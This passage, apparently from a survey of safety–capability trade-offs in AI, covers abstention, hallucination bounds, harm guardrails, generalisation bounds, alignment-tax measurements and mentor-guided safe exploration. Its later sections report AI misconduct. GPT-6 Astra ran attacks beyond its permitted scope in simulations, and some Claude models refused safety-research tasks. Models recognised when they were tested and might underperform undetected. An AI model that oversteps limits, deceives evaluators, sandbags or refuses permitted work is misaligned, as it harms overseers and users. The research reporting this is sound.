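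Most systems therefore abstain when their confidence is low and accept some errors. Suppose a system gets 1,000 questions and is 99% sure of its answers to 800 of them, 80% sure for 150 and 50% sure for 50. If those confidences are accurate, the average results are as follows.

| Questions it answers | Share answered | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 937 | 63 | 6.3% |
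| At least 80% sure | 95% | 912 | 38 | 4.0% |
| 99% sure | 80% | 792 | 8 | 1.0% |

Plotting the last column against the share answered gives what *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the risk-coverage curve, where "risk" means error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on it. A developer can fix the error rate and answer as many questions as possible, or fix the share answered and make as few errors as possible. As the system refuses more questions, it loses more correct answers for each error avoided. Refusing the 50 least certain questions loses one correct answer per error avoided, while refusing the next 150 loses four.

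### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers then proved a lower bound on such errors and described a way to avoid the bound.

The bound concerns base models, which developers have trained only to imitate text. Imagine a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and the task of sorting one kind from the other. A base model can do this sorting if we call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that generated only valid statements, with about the right frequencies, would therefore sort well. Where sorting is impossible, generation has to go wrong too. If s is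 the sorting error rate and |V| is the number of valid statements, then

error rate of the model ≥ 2s − |V|/|E| − m.

The last term, m, measures miscalibration. For the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, m is the difference between their total probability under the model and in the training distribution.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen. The share of such questions is easy to estimate with a method of Alan Turing's. If 20% of the training examples are about people who appear only once, about 20% of new questions will be about people who don't appear at all. With r for the share of these one-off examples and N for the number of examples, every learning algorithm satisfies, with probability at least 99%,

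error rate ≥ r − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − m.

For a billion examples and r = 20%, a model with m = 0 has to err at least 19% of the time. (For 10,000 examples the correction term is about 0.9, and the bound is empty.)

A model can escape the bound only if m is large. A system that looks up birthdays in a database and says "I don't know" about everyone else never gets a birthday wrong, but it imitates the training text poorly, because people who state a birthday there usually know it. Standard pretraining pushes m towards zero, so Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination inevitable only for base models. Later training can reward a different goal, and the lower bound may then no longer imply that the model makes errors.

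Abstaining loses almost nothing in this case, because nearly all the withheld answers would have been wrong. Out of 1,000 birthday questions, 200 are about people the model has never seen, and guessing on those would get about half a question right on average and more than 199 wrong. The toy assistant, by contrast, gives up 45 useful answers to avoid 5 harms. Even when abstaining loses little, it doesn't supply the missing information.

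Kalai and colleagues think that models keep guessing after later training partly because of how developers grade them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then scores on average

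p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9. (At t = 0.75 it is 3, although the paper prints 2.) The penalty is also the slope of the trade-off. An unclear request to the toy assistant is harmless with probability 0.9, which is why that frontier gives up nine users per harm. In the table above, the groups at 50% and 80% confidence have prices of one and four for the same reason. A better scoring rule encourages a model to run at a sensible point on its curve, but the curve itself improves only if the model learns to tell more cases apart.

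The analysis treats all errors as equally bad, so a wrong birthday counts the same as a wrong dose of medicine. The definition of an error is also an issue. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala had no separate notion of truth, and a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it made a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

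### A cautious estimate of harm

A system can also abstain from actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of harm. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. The committee's average estimate of the probability of harm could be too low, but its highest estimate can't be lower than that member's.

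The guardrail starts with a set of theories and a prior probability for each. As data arrive, it calculates each theory's posterior probability by multiplying the prior by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It rejects a proposed action if the probability of harm under any of the kept theories is above a limit C.

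The true theory can lose posterior probability through bad luck. But if the data really come from it, the reciprocal of its posterior doesn't rise on average, so the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the guardrail therefore keeps the true theory forever with probability at least 1 − δ, and its estimates of harm are never too low. This holds even if the data don't come from a fixed source. (For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues have a simpler version that eventually works, but they give no number for how much data it takes.)

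Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%. Then α has to be below 0.0005, say 0.0004. Suppose three theories remain, with posteriors of 95%, 4.9% and 0.1%, and the chance of harm from some action is 0.01%, 0.1% and 60% under them, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.07%, but the guardrail keeps the third theory, so the guardrail's estimate is 60% and it will almost certainly reject the action.

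Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. To make reward and safety conflict, they had the machine explode if a single reward was too high. The guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths but little reward. The machine had 1,024 equally likely settings, so a 95% guarantee would have needed α below 0.00005, at the very cautious end. Safety also depended on the limit C. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, since 25 actions with a 10% chance of death each are fatal 93% of the time.

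More data doesn't always remove the caution. If a false theory matches the true one on every observation so far, their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. A theory such as "everything is normal, except that this one untried action is a catastrophe" can block that action for as long as nobody tries it. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. This is the same problem as the million exceptions, but here the designer can give exceptions a low prior and set α high enough to discard them.

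### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee depends heavily on the prior. If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, its posterior probability stays at zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The guardrail would then tend to rely on whichever theories predict the data best, and those may predict harm poorly.

Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, shows that a learner that relies on a prior does worse in some worlds that are unlikely under that prior. Suppose the prior gives each possible world a weight between 0 and 1, and that for every learner, the largest product of a world's weight and the learner's expected loss in that world is at least β. If a learner's expected loss is below β in every world with a weight of at least 1/2, the largest product must come from a world with a weight below 1/2, so the expected loss in that world is more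 than 2β.

For example, suppose an action is either useful or disastrous, and the data don't show which. The prior weights are 0.9 for useful and 0.1 for disastrous. Refusing a useful action gives a loss of 1, and so does taking a disastrous one. If the learner acts with probability q, the weighted losses are 0.9(1 − q) and 0.1q. The larger of these is smallest at q = 0.9, where both are 0.09. A learner that always acts has no loss in the likely world and a loss of 1 in the unlikely one. To cut its loss in the unlikely world to 0.1, it must act with probability 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.9 in the likely world. The prior helps the learner decide where to accept the loss, but the learner can't avoid loss in both worlds without data that separate them.

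This doesn't prove that priors are dangerous, because the world in which the learner does badly may never occur, and a learner with a correct prior loses nothing by using it. More resources can weaken the trade-off. Majumdar calculated bounds for an agent that had to find objects in small grid worlds. The trade-off was stricter when the agent could choose from 5 policies than when it could choose from 50.

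But the result weakens the claim that information removes the limits, because the information also has to be true, and the data can't confirm it where the competing theories agree. The toy assistant's follow-up question, for example, separates harmless from harmful requests only if people who intend harm answer honestly. If they lie and the assistant believes them, it serves all 995 legitimate users and contributes to all 5 harms, as it would have without asking.

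## The view that real models have to be measured

Both views so far rest on theorems about whole classes of learning problems. A third view is that people can learn very little from these theorems about the networks they actually use. For a large network, a classical generalisation bound usually permits any error rate, so it can't guarantee that the network is safe, but the lack of a guarantee isn't evidence that the network is unsafe. On this view, researchers have to train models and measure how much capability they lose when they are made safer.

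### Networks that can memorise noise

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. *Rethinking Generalisation* (Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, 2019) discusses an influential experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017) that shows why the classical bounds are vacuous for large networks. Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck". Standard image networks still learned to reproduce every label. Networks also fitted shuffled labels with very few errors on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs.

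Shuffled labels contain nothing to learn, so a network that fits all of them still gets about 90% of new images wrong. The gap between its training error and its expected loss is therefore about 0.9. The classical bounds depend only on the richness of the class and the number of examples, which are the same for real and shuffled labels, so any valid bound of this kind must allow an equally large gap for real labels. Networks of the same design trained on real labels were among the best image classifiers of their time, but such a bound can't guarantee that they get fewer than about 90% of new images wrong.

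A bound can fail even if it counts only the networks that training would actually produce, as Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019. In their examples, the trained network does well on new data, but for each training set they can construct a second dataset that looks like an ordinary random sample and that the network gets almost entirely wrong. A bound that covers all these networks on nearly all samples must also cover each network paired with its bad dataset, so it can't rule out a gap of nearly 1 between error on a sample and error on new data. Their examples are artificial, and other networks may not have this property.

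Marcu and Prügel-Bennett think the classical approach asks for too much. It tries to rule out every bad rule that fits the data, when it would be enough for most of the rules that fit to be good. In their simplest model, a learner picks at random among the rules that fit all n examples, and its expected error is

a / (a + b + n),

where a and b describe how error rates are spread over the class. A smaller a means that the class suits the task better. With ten labels, b is a/9. If a is 1,000 and n is 50,000, the expected error is about 2%, however many rules the class contains. With shuffled labels every rule is equally bad, which corresponds to an extremely large a, and the formula gives 90%. This explains both results, but only after the fact, because a depends on the data and is hard to calculate in advance. The model also treats the errors of different rules as independent.

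### Bounds for language models

The finite-class bound is too loose to be useful for a language model. If a model has 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each, there are 2^(64 billion) possible models. With 456,285 training questions, the bound on the gap between measured and true accuracy is about 220, but the gap can't exceed 1 because accuracy lies between 0 and 1.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that bounds can be vacuous even if a developer changes only the wording of a model's instructions. For instance, if the instructions are 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the permitted gap is 0.17 with 10,000 examples but 1.2 with 200.

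Some recent bounds do better by charging only for what training changes. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, start with Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and train it on tasks whose answers a program can check. One copy of the model, the teacher, learns in the usual way. It then teaches another copy, the student, in which training can adjust very few numbers, and Zhu and colleagues round each of those numbers to one of five levels. Suppose describing the student's changes takes C bits, there are m training questions, and the student answers each one n times. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

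true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

If the changes take 5,000 bits, about the size of a hundred words of plain text, then 456,285 questions with 64 answers each give a gap of about 0.07 at 95% confidence. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 questions, which adds about 0.02 to the gap.

Zhu and colleagues obtained bounds for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's and within 6–11% of the student's actual accuracy. But the guarantee required giving up some accuracy, since the students kept only 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. When they used a standard method with more adjustable numbers, the bounds were vacuous.

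These bounds hold only if the questions a model gets in use come from the same source as its training questions. Nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed enough without losing accuracy. The proof also requires the original model to be independent of the training questions, which is hard to be sure of when the questions are public. Like the earlier bounds, these cover only average performance, not rare disasters.

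Non-vacuous bounds can also be very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's error in predicting the next token by counting the internal features it uses instead of its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the bound was 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and 7.37 in actual measurements. The bound therefore guarantees only that the model narrows about 50,000 candidates down to the equivalent of 29,000, when it actually narrows them down to about 165. Getting this bound took 200,000 calibration samples. With 32,000, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

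A simple test on fresh data often gives a better guarantee. If a developer fixes the model before anyone looks at the test questions, the class contains only one rule, so the size of the network no longer matters. With 10,000 fresh questions, true accuracy is at most about 0.012 below measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. Zhu and colleagues include a result of this kind for data from a new source. The theorem behind such a test applies as long as the test questions resemble the ones the model will meet.

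### What the UK institute wants from theory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, wants theory to predict how particular networks will behave. Its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, starts from the fact that infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ on other inputs. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some functions rather than others, which comes from its architecture, training procedure and the order of its data. AISI is concerned that a network could behave well throughout training without having learned the intended goal, because it has learned something else that has produced the same behaviour so far.

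AISI asks which of these design choices favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and whether researchers could tell the two apart early enough in training to intervene. It notes that most current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs are devised after the fact, whereas a useful theory would predict the failures.

Some of AISI's questions do call for bounds, but on quantities other than average error. For example, it asks how quickly a model forgets its safety training when a developer trains it further on something else. If theory could guarantee that the refusal rate for harmful requests falls by at most 0.1 percentage points per thousand new examples, a developer could add 10,000 examples and know that the rate would fall by at most one point. AISI also asks for a bound on the probability that some jailbreak (an input that gets round a model's safety training) still works, and for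 a bound that links an attacker's power to the severity of the harm, which could range from a typo in a hospital document to a hundredfold overdose.

AISI wants these guarantees to apply to agents that can run on real hardware, since much of the existing theory concerns idealised reasoners that no computer could run. The agenda lists impossibility results among the things theory can contribute, so AISI still considers limits worth studying. But most of these questions are still open, and developers have to make decisions before anyone answers them.

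### What safety training costs

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, measured the alignment tax in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model for safety on a dataset of 10,000 examples, first showing it good answers and then pairs of better and worse ones. They repeated the training with orthogonal gradient projection, a method meant to protect the model's other skills. Higher scores are better in every row.

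| Test | Qwen: original | Safety training | With projection | Llama: original | Safety training | With projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
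| Hard science questions | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
| Exam questions, many subjects | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

Ordinary safety training made both models much safer on these tests and much worse at following instructions. They also lost most of their factual recall, although they had very little to begin with. Their reasoning showed less sign of damage. On hard science questions, Qwen's score fell by about three points and Llama's rose by four.

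Sun and colleagues attribute part of the loss to interference: safety training pushes the parameters in directions that matter for other skills. Their method estimates some of those directions from a few hundred examples of general tasks and removes them from each training step. If g is the gradient for safety, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the protected directions, the method follows

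g − U(Uᵀg)

in place of g. Suppose a model has two parameters, the best change for safety is (3, 4), and only the first parameter affects general skill. The method drops the 3 and makes the change (0, 4). If the step is small, general skill stays the same and the model gets 16/25 of the safety improvement. If the best change had been (5, 0), nothing would be left, and the method could make no progress. So it only helps when safety and general skill depend on different directions, at least in part. Sun and colleagues protect just two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. That leaves plenty of room for safety training, but it also leaves many other skills unprotected.

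For Qwen, the method restored nearly all the lost ability to follow instructions and slightly raised the StrongReject score, but the WildChat and exam scores fell by about two points each. For Llama, it recovered 14 points in following instructions, but scores fell by 5 points on one safety test and 14 on the other. The Llama result could be just a different operating point on the same trade-off.

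Sun and colleagues also report an average gain over ten tests, which for Qwen rises from 34.0% to 42.7% with projection. They warn readers not to rely on this figure alone. It averages percentage changes, so a rise from 0.5 to 3.0 correct answers per hundred factual questions counts heavily. That test alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement.

The clearest joint gain comes from a run in which Qwen learned only from pairs of answers. Adding projection improved eight of the ten scores, including all four for safety, and lowered the other two by less than a point. In a run that used only good answers, projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with a more traditional remedy, mixing in 10,000 general examples, took over four hours.

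### Refusals, partial answers and monitoring

A model can also become less useful by refusing harmless requests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused tasks. Such refusals may slow down the research that is supposed to make models safer.

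Models can sometimes give a partial answer instead of helping fully or refusing. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's main score in tests of harmful requests is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's responses and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details can therefore pass. Suppose the toy assistant could give all 50 unclear requests a general answer worth half a full answer to legitimate users and nothing to people who intend harm. It would provide the equivalent of 972.5 full answers with no harms, compared with 950 if it refused those requests. It still couldn't tell the unclear requests apart, but the frontier was drawn for an assistant that could only answer fully or refuse.

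According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 at handling harmful requests safely and at helping with legitimate ones. It was also more robust to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18.

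These are OpenAI's results for its own product. OpenAI also built its tests of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This probably makes a new model look slightly better than it is, because almost any different model would get some of those cases right.

The evidence about other models is similar. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6, with no increase in unnecessary refusals. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in December 2025, reports that AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules but several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold increase. Capability rose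 quickly over the same period, with success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks going from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Still, AISI's testers found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

Monitoring a model can make each answer more expensive without changing it, so some of the cost of safety doesn't show up in test scores. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run it with tools, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost only as "significant".

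### When the more capable model does more harm

Other measurements suggest that harm can rise with capability. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI gave the model a simulated security test with limits on what it could attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI clarified the limits in the instructions.

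AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such behaviour, so these aren't estimates of harm in public use. According to AISI, the main limitation is that a model may notice it is in a simulation and behave differently.

The rate of completed attacks also depends on both inclination and skill. If a model attempts an attack in 30% of runs and succeeds in a fifth of those attempts, it completes one in 6% of runs. A more skilful model that attempts attacks equally often and nearly always succeeds would complete one in almost 30%. A model could therefore become more dangerous by becoming more skilful, even if its inclinations didn't change. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation here, though, because AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often in general.

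Astra is more skilful than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI instructed models to break into a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the task easier than AISI intended.

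OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the results of one of OpenAI's main comparisons, a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This finding and AISI's could easily both be correct, because ordinary coding tasks rarely give a model an opportunity to attack anyone, while AISI designed its simulations around such opportunities.

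Incident counts also don't measure how bad each incident is. According to *Section 4a*, Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions at a uniquely low rate, but the ones it took had more dramatic consequences.

This is a reason not to assume that a model becomes safer whenever its average behaviour improves. It doesn't show that capability has to bring harm, because Astra and Sol differ in many ways besides capability, including their training, and either might be well below the frontier.

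### Measured costs and proven limits

Each measurement gives a lower bound on the capability-risk frontier. If a system scores 80 at a risk of 1%, the frontier at that risk is at least 80 for anyone with the same data, computation and other information. Testing more systems can raise this lower bound, but it can't establish an upper bound, as a theorem that proves a limit does.

So if a new method improves both capability and safety with the same resources, the old system wasn't on the frontier. A measured alignment tax is the capability lost with the methods people have tried so far, which may be more than necessary. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's instruction-following score by 12.4 points, but with projection the drop was 0.4 points at about the same level of safety.

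The comparison requires equal resources, though, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have trained Astra with the same data and computation as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol may have been on the frontier for its resources, with Astra's frontier further out. The comparison by Sun and colleagues is better controlled because it uses the same original models and safety examples. However, projection needed a few hundred extra examples and about 60% more training time in the run they timed.

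Measurement can refute a claimed limit if the claim is specific enough. For example, the result with projection would disprove a claim that no one could raise Qwen's StrongReject score above 90 without losing at least five points in instruction following. But no measurement can show that there is no limit. If successive methods reduce the drop in instruction following from 12 points to 5, then to 2 and then to 1, the smallest possible drop could be zero or 0.9. The limits already proved also still apply where their assumptions hold.

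Even the lower bound is only as reliable as the measurement of risk, and a model that recognises tests can make its risk look lower than it is. Apollo Research, a testing company quoted in the AI publication Transformer, didn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra was more often aware that it was being evaluated. OpenAI also reports that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is less useful for monitoring than Sol's. OpenAI thinks it would probably fail to notice if Astra secretly underperformed on a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

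Better tests would help, but testers need some idea of what to look for. AISI drew on earlier incidents when it assessed Astra, and it says that detecting failures no previous model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

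## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that learns on the job, for instance in an operating theatre, may not be able to start over after a dangerous failure the way a tester can in a simulation.

An agent can take a familiar action that pays 1/2 per step, or an action that nobody has tried. In the good world, the untried action pays 1 per step. In the bad world, it destroys the agent at once. Let p be the probability that the agent ever tries it. Until it does, it sees exactly the same things in both worlds, so p must be the same in both. In the bad world, the agent is destroyed with probability p. In the good world, with probability 1 − p it earns only 1/2 per step when it could have earned 1, so on average it forgoes at least (1 − p)/2 per step. Therefore

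risk in the bad world + 2 × (reward forgone per step in the good world) ≥ 1.

An agent that keeps its risk to 1% gives up at least 0.495 in reward per step, nearly everything the untried action could add. No algorithm can make both the risk and the forgone reward small. More experience with the familiar action doesn't help, because the agent can only tell the two worlds apart by trying the action that might be fatal.

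A trap is a state from which no later action can restore good outcomes, and destruction is one kind. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an example in which one of two actions gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the other leads to a state that gives no reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

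### Good averages and fatal mistakes

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, the gap between what it achieved and what a reference policy would have achieved. The goal is usually sublinear regret, meaning the average gap per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. When mistakes can be fatal, a small average gap does not make an agent safe. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster at each step looks nearly perfect on average, but its chance of surviving 100,000 steps is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.00005. To survive that long with 99% probability, it would need a risk of about one in ten million per step.

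Most regret guarantees either assume that mistakes can be undone or don't count the lasting harm from those that can't. Some researchers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Others return the agent to the start after each episode, as in a video game. Others compare the agent only with what was still possible from its current position, so an agent in a trap counts as doing perfectly well.

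Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the fatal action on each visit to the edge of a trap has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 visits.

### Agents that try everything

A designer might ask for less than low regret and require only that an agent do well eventually. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies such agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, the gap between its expected future reward and the best still attainable goes to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap go to zero on average over time. Asymptotic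 optimality is a lenient standard because past mistakes don't count against the agent, but Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that meets it will usually be destroyed or incapacitated.

"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Given this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when, after some point, the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it with any fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated". The result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is almost the same.

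The proof first shows that such an agent must try every plan that a program could describe infinitely often. Take the plan of pressing a red button whenever a certain light is on. Suppose the light keeps coming on, but the agent presses the button exactly ten times and then stops. Imagine a second world that has been identical so far, but where the eleventh press brings maximal reward forever. A program could describe this world too, so the agent has to become optimal there as well. But it never presses the button again and its actual rewards stay below the maximum, so the gap between the rewards it gets and those it could get doesn't close. This contradicts asymptotic optimality, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. The same argument applies to every other plan that a program could describe.

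If one of those plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. That chance approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

The theorem gives no timescale, so the thousandth attempt could come after a billion years. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. As Cohen and colleagues note, a chess program that can't destroy itself hasn't lost anything. The standard of asymptotic optimality is also extreme, because it requires the agent to check every possibility, however absurd. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he didn't meet this standard because he thought it unlikely and never tested it.

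A Bayesian agent, which weighs possibilities by their probability, can also stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives nothing at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it never will, and it discounts each step's reward to 90% of the previous step's. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, less than the familiar action's 0.5, so the agent sticks with the familiar action even though it may be missing a higher reward. Whether such an agent stops exploring before it reaches a trap depends on its prior.

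The theorem is a good reason not to demand asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't show that every capable agent is doomed. An agent can accept missing some opportunities, though the two-world example shows how much it may lose this way if it has no other source of information.

### Exploring through a mentor

One such source is a mentor, a trusted adviser whom the agent can ask what to do. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. To learn something, it lets the mentor choose the action and watches what happens. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. It is more likely to defer when it expects the mentor's actions to change its beliefs a lot.

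Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that its expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot forever. Once it can accurately predict the results of the mentor's policy, it would switch to that policy if its own were worse.

They also tested Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step forever, and the agents had to find dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

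But Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and destroy itself. The guarantee also compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position, so Mentee satisfies it even in a trap if the mentor could do no better from there.

Kosoy proves a stronger result for simpler environments. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent at each step either acts or lets a mentor act and observes the mentor's action. In every state, the mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a best action with probability above some fixed number ε.

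This helps in the two-world example because the mentor's behaviour depends on which world they are in. In the good world, the untried action is the best one, so the mentor takes it more than, say, 5% of the time. In the bad world, the mentor never takes it. Suppose the agent delegates up to 90 times and adopts the untried action only if it sees the mentor take it. The agent is then never destroyed in the bad world, and in the good world it misses the better action with a probability of less than 0.95^90, or about 1%, so the loss is now small in both worlds.

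Kosoy's general algorithm starts with a finite list of theories about the environment and the mentor. It repeatedly picks one at random according to its current probability and follows the best policy under that theory for a while. Before each action, it checks whether, under every theory still on the list, the mentor might take that action. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the mentor. A delegation tends to be informative because the remaining theories disagree about what the mentor might do. Since the list is finite, there is a limit to how much the agent can learn about which theory is correct.

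The agent drops theories whose probability falls below a threshold, so it has a small chance of dropping the true one, much as in the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues. A lower threshold reduces that chance but allows more delegations.

The algorithm's regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing far better than its mentor. For example, a mentor who chooses at random among ten safe actions meets the conditions, and the agent will still learn which action is best. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, and the bound on the number of times it delegates to the mentor rises tenfold.

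The bounds are loose, though. With 100 theories, ten actions and ε = 10%, the worst-case regret bound guarantees nothing until the planning horizon exceeds 90 trillion steps, if we take the theorem's unspecified constant to be 1. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

Kosoy's earlier work led towards this result. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward, while the mentor knows both. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the agent see the reward and requires much less of the mentor. It also allows for corrupt states, in which the reward signal and the mentor's advice become unreliable.

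One proof behind the 2017 post's result discards every state that the agent can't reach from the start. This doesn't remove traps, because an agent can reach a trap from the start even though it can't get back. Michael Cohen, a commenter on the post, had suspected that this step limited the result to environments without traps.

MIRI's *New paper* (2019), a summary by the research institute Kosoy was associated with, describes the long-term aim as a theory of learning systems that work with humans and have formal guarantees, including guarantees of safety. Under certain assumptions, the agent never tampers with its reward or with the mentor's advice, and the protection against traps also covers harmful changes to the agent itself.

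### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

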